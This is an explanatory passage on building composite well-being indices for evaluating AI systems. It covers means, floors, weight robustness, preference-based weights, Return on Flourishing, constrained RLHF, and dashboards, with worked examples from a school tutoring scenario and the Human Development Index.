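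The geometric mean multiplies the three scores and takes the cube root, so it depends on proportional changes. Raising A's calmness from 30 to 31 helps as much as raising its marks from 90 to 93. This penalises low scores, which is why Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean for the Flourishing AI Benchmark. But high scores can still offset a low one, and if A's calmness score were 39, A would beat B.

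A geometric mean also needs a meaningful zero, because renumbering the answers can change which product ranks higher. Suppose one product scores 7 and 3 on two questions with answers from 1 to 7, and another scores 4.5 on both. The first product ranks higher, by 4.58 to 4.50. If the developer numbers the same answers from 0 to 6, the second ranks higher, by 3.50 to 3.46. The rule doesn't work for negative numbers, so a developer can't apply it directly to the gains and losses that a trial measures.

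With a floor, a high score on one measure can't make up for a score below a set level on another, and differences above that level don't count. Suppose the school maximises understanding, with floors of 40 for marks and calmness, and system C scores 95 for understanding and 41 for each of the other two. C wins, although it has the lowest arithmetic mean of the three systems (59) and the lowest geometric mean (54.3). A small measurement error near a floor can also reverse the decision. A system with a true calmness score of 42 and a standard error of 3 has about a one in four chance of scoring below 40 and failing.

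### Trade-offs hidden inside an index

Publishers of indices often don't work out how much of one component their rules trade for another. *Mashup Indices of Development* (Ravallion, 2011) examined this problem in country rankings, with the Human Development Index as the main example. In 2010, the United Nations replaced the index's arithmetic mean with a geometric one, so that a high score on one component could no longer make up for a low score on another at a constant rate.

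As a side effect of the change, the new index valued an extra year of life expectancy at almost $9,000 of yearly income per person in the richest countries and about 50 cents in Zimbabwe, by Ravallion's calculation. A policy that added a year to Zimbabwe's life expectancy would have lowered the country's index if it cost each person a dollar a year. Zimbabwe's income score was so low that improving its other scores barely raised the product. The country would have needed a life expectancy of more than 150 years to catch up with the one ranked just above it through longer lives alone.

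A developer could have the same problem with an assistant that scores 60, 60 and 1. Raising the last score from 1 to 1.5 improves the geometric mean as much as raising one of the others from 60 to 90. The developer would have a strong incentive to pursue a half-point gain that might be noise.

Members of the UN team replied that nobody was supposed to maximise the index, so its trade-offs did not express values. Ravallion (2010), in *Human Development Index Debate Round 2*, found this inconsistent, because the team had also called the old index deficient for having constant trade-offs. A developer who trains a system on an index can't use the UN team's defence, because training maximises the index.

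An index with better trade-offs can also produce odd rankings. An alternative index that Ravallion favoured valued extra years of life more evenly, but it moved Qatar from 38th place to third and New Zealand from third to 18th. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* agrees that the alternative has more sensible trade-offs but finds the UN's rankings more sensible. Developers should probably check both what a point on one measure is worth in points on the others and whether the index ranks familiar products believably.

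An index can also reward the easiest improvements. A cabinet minister told Ravallion that the president had demanded a quick rise in the country's position in the World Bank's ease of doing business ranking. The minister picked the key indicators, changed a few laws and improved the ranking markedly, but admitted that this was unlikely to do much for the country's development.

### Testing whether the weights matter

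People who disagree about weights may still agree on a range. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, assume agreement on the smallest and largest acceptable weight for each component, then test whether a comparison holds for all weights within those limits. Suppose everyone at the school accepts a weight between 0.2 and 0.5 for calmness. As that weight rises, A's average falls from 78 to 60 while B's stays at 68, so neither is better across the whole range. In the working-paper version, more than two-thirds of countries' improvements on the Human Development Index between 1980 and 2013 failed such a test.

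Publishers often offer the weaker reassurance that their index correlates highly with a version using other weights. Ravallion shows why this isn't enough, using the World Bank's index of countries' policies as an example. The Bank used the index to allocate cheap loans and gave extra weight to governance. The index had a correlation of 0.96 with an equally weighted version, but the loan per head rose roughly with the fifth power of the index, so a country with a 4% higher score got about 22% more money. Ravallion estimated that the extra weight on governance changed the allocation by at least 20% for 31 of 77 countries. Training can similarly magnify small differences in score, so a developer should compare the systems that different weights produce as well as the scores.

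### Where weights can come from

Equal weights are popular partly because they look neutral. Wydick (2026) argues that convention and precedent too often determine how researchers build indices. Experts can choose better weights when the question is factual, such as which algebra skills predict success next year, but they have no special authority on value judgements, such as how much a calm evening should count relative to marks.

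Statistical methods can't determine how much weight each measure should get. A common method gives more weight to measures that correlate strongly with the others. This makes sense when the measures are several questions about one thing, such as anxiety. But if they cover separate goods, a good could get a low weight merely because it varies independently of the rest.

Another option is to ask people to choose between lives. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012), in *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction*, compiled 136 aspects of well-being from philosophy, psychology and economics and analysed the answers of 4,608 Americans. In a typical question, people chose between somewhat better health and slightly more freedom of choice for the next four years, with everything else equal. The researchers randomly varied the aspects and the size of the differences to estimate how much each aspect affected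 people's choices.

For personal choices, the well-being of one's family came first, followed by the family's happiness, one's own health, being a moral person and family relationships. Financial security and mental health also came near the top. Power over others, social status and a high relative income came last, though this may be partly because people answered according to the preferences they would like to have. Benjamin and colleagues accept that hypothetical choices can be biased, but prefer them to experts' opinions about what people should care about.

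These weights apply only to small changes, because how much people want more of something depends on how much they already have. Benjamin, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *What Do People Want?*, therefore asked people to rate their current level of each aspect from 0 to 100, then choose between changes of 1 to 8 points from those levels. A point of life satisfaction was worth about twice as much as a point of the average aspect, while many aspects of family well-being, health and financial stability were worth 5 to 20 times as much. Family, money and health also come first in a revised version based on 896 people.

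Points on different measures are hard to compare because a point of health and a point of friendship have no natural common size. In the researchers' analogy, whether people value watermelons more than grapes depends on whether we count pieces or pounds. The main results held when the researchers measured changes in standard deviations instead of points, but a developer who changes the scale of one question has to recalculate its weight.

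Preferences also differed far more within demographic groups than between them. An average set of weights may therefore suit few users, and guessing a user's weights from their age or sex would not help much. The developer could let users set their own weights. The OECD's Better Life Index, which Ravallion praises, lets visitors change the weights and see how countries' rankings change. A study assistant could offer similar settings for marks and calmness. But users have little reason to give weight to effects on other people, and a pupil with low hopes may give none to understanding.

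For effects on people who don't use the product, some form of public deliberation seems more appropriate. Ravallion suggests that an index could start a debate about its weights, but observes that the Human Development Index kept equal weights for its three components for 20 years. Publishing a total too early may even discourage debate, because the calculation can hide a political decision.

### Giving more weight to the worst-off

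Weights can apply to people as well as to measures. In the Sierra Leone trial, Gemini raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations for pupils who started well behind and 0.45 for those who started well ahead. If the two groups are equally large and every pupil counts equally, Gemini's average gain is 0.255, which is higher than that of a hypothetical program that raises both groups by 0.20. The hypothetical program has the higher weighted average if each pupil who started behind counts more than about 1.8 times as much as one who started ahead.

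One way to set such a weight is to give each extra point less value the more points a person already has. If a point's value is inversely proportional to the person's current level, a small gain for someone whose life satisfaction is 3 counts about 2.7 times (8/3) as much as the same gain for someone at 8. This amounts to taking a geometric mean across people. At the extreme, a developer could count only the worst-off group. That protects the group completely, but a 0.01-point gain for its members would outweigh a one-point gain for everyone else.

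Averaging each measure separately can hide whether the same people do badly on all of them. Suppose 10% of pupils do badly on each of three measures. They may be the same pupils each time, or three different groups that together make up 30% of the school. The three averages could be identical in both cases. The Multidimensional Poverty Index addresses this by adding up the deprivations within each household before counting poor households. A household counts as poor if its deprivations make up at least 30% of the total weight.

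That index still has to trade one deprivation against another. Health gets a third of the weight, split between two indicators, and living standards get another third, split between six. A child's death therefore counts for 1/6, the same as three living-standard indicators at 1/18 each. Ravallion points out that this makes a child's death count as much as having a dirt floor, cooking with wood and lacking goods such as a radio, telephone or bicycle. Few people would accept that trade if asked directly.

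### Return on Flourishing

Ruan and colleagues propose a composite for judging AI systems that also takes account of cost. It covers physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Flourishing, *F*, is a weighted sum of the six, with weights that add up to 1, and Return on Flourishing is

RoF = Δ*F* / *C*

where Δ*F* is the change in flourishing and *C* is the resources invested. In another version of *F*, the sum runs over people, with weights that can favour the disadvantaged.

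Suppose a firm spends £2 million on an AI system, and its workers' scores change by +2 for physical well-being, +3 for emotional, +10 for financial, −6 for relational, −1 for spiritual and 0 for planetary. With equal weights, *F* rises by 8/6, or 1.33 points, and the return is 0.67 points per million pounds. *F* rises because better finances make up for worse relationships. It would fall only if relationships had more than about 32% of the weight, with the other five measures sharing the rest equally.

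Ruan and colleagues recognise that a weighted sum can hide such losses, so they add separate conditions for approving or expanding a system:

- The overall return is positive compared with what would have happened otherwise.
- No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
- No substantially affected group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds up under other weights, measures, time spans and assumptions about cause.
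- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

These conditions would catch many hidden losses, depending on how people set the details. If relational well-being fell from 70 to 64 and the threshold was 60, the system would still pass the threshold test. It could still fail overall if the night shift's score had dropped from 70 to 40, provided that someone had reported that shift's results and people had agreed beforehand that such a loss was unacceptable. Ruan and colleagues want affected people to help set the thresholds and weights, rather than the company setting them alone.

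In an example of the procedure, an imaginary firm introduces generative AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers have less autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. The firm would have to redesign the change, perhaps with job guarantees, retraining and a share of the gains, and then test it again.

The conditions don't appear in the objective that Ruan and colleagues propose for AI systems themselves:

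*R* = αΠ + β*F*

Here Π is profit, engagement, efficiency or output, and α and β are weights. If both weights are 0.5, a system that raises Π by 10 and lowers *F* by 4 improves its score by 3. Training would favour that behaviour, even though some components of *F* could fall by more than 4. If Π is in millions of pounds, β/α is the number of millions that the developer would give up for one point of flourishing. The paper predicts that β will approach 1 as advanced AI makes goods abundant, but flourishing would dominate only if α became small enough, and the formula doesn't specify that it will.

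A ratio can also mislead when a developer has to choose one project. A £10,000 change that adds 1 point has twice the return per pound of a £400,000 change that adds 20 points, although the second does far more good. The developer would need to know what else it could do with the £390,000 it would save by choosing the first.

Ruan and colleagues say nobody has calibrated the weights with data or tested the framework in a field trial or randomised evaluation. They do not consider it ready to be used on its own as an AI system's reward. For now, its most useful part may be the approval conditions, which a company could adopt without calculating a return.

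### Floors as training constraints

A developer can build a floor into training instead of checking it only afterwards. Latham and Moharrami (2026), in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, analyse a version in which one set of ratings comes from the main users and another from a group the developer wants to protect. The problem is to

maximise E[*r*<sub>1</sub>] − η*D*, subject to E[*r*<sub>2</sub>] ≥ *J*<sub>min</sub>

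where *r*<sub>1</sub> is the main users' score, *r*<sub>2</sub> is the protected group's score, *J*<sub>min</sub> is the floor, and η*D* is the penalty for departing from the model's earlier behaviour. The usual method is to train on *r*<sub>1</sub> + λ*r*<sub>2</sub>, raising λ while the protected score is below the floor and lowering it, to zero if necessary, while the score is above.

The same method works for two benefits to one person. Suppose a tutor can either give the answer, which scores 0.9 for approval and 0.2 for learning, or ask for an attempt, which scores 0.5 and 0.8. It starts by doing each half the time, and η is 0.1. Trained on approval alone, it gives the answer about 98% of the time, and average learning falls to 0.21. If the developer sets a floor of 0.5 for learning, training raises the weight on learning, λ, to two-thirds. At that value the two replies have equal combined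 scores, so the tutor asks for an attempt half the time and just meets the floor.

This floor applies to the average. Half of the tutor's replies still score just 0.2 for learning, and some pupils might get only those replies. Latham and Moharrami point out that their guarantee doesn't cover individual prompts or responses, or changes in the kinds of prompt people send. A developer who wants to protect every group needs a separate floor for each, and some combinations of floors may be impossible to meet.

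Setting the floor is also hard because raters usually compare replies in pairs, and adding 10 to the score of every reply to a prompt would leave all their choices unchanged. An absolute floor of 0.5 therefore has no meaning until the developer sets the zero point in some other way, such as with test results. Latham and Moharrami note that a floor relative to the earlier model, such as "at least 0.1 better than before", avoids this problem. But if the earlier model was harmful, a small improvement may not be enough.

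Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, combine weights for some objectives with floors for others. They warn that the standard method can oscillate, as the model and λ keep overshooting in response to each other. It may then meet the floor on average during training while the final model, the one people use, does not. They propose predicting the next change in both and correcting for it. They prove that this settles on the best solution in an idealised setting, and close to it for models with realistic limitations.

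Even with a stable method, the developer still has to choose how strict the constraint should be. In experiments on a small language model, *Provably Efficient Direct Primal-Dual Optimization for Constrained Preference Learning* (2025) found that allowing more harm in the constraint made replies more helpful and less harmless. A developer can run training at several thresholds and show the people affected how helpful and how harmless the replies are at each one.

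### Leaving out the total

A dashboard such as the one in IEEE 7010 uses none of these formulas. It settles the choice between two systems only if one is at least as good as the other on every measure and better on at least one. A and B don't meet that condition, so the school has to decide whether the extra marks and understanding are worth the anxiety.

Separate scores are more useful than a total for deciding what to change. Two schools could have the same average but need different help, because one has anxious pupils who understand the material and the other has calm pupils who don't. Ravallion makes this argument about poverty, where some areas lack income and others lack services. A government that allocated cash and services by a combined index would send some of each to the wrong places.

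A dashboard's weakness is that someone still has to weigh the scores, and may do so without saying how. Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues think demand for a summary is apparently inevitable, so readers end up improvising their own weights. For example, a sales manager may look at marks while a school counsellor looks at calmness. If the sales manager decides, marks get most of the weight, whatever the dashboard's designers intended.

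Thomas and Uminsky, who prefer separate scores to a single total, give the example of SoftBank, a Japanese telecommunications company that used performance metrics for three time spans. The school could do the same with scores from the first week, the end of term and six months later. It would also need to name the people who will decide, including some pupils and teachers, and have them write down their reasons. If they choose A, they should have to explain why a calmness score of 30 is acceptable and what they will do for the anxious pupils.
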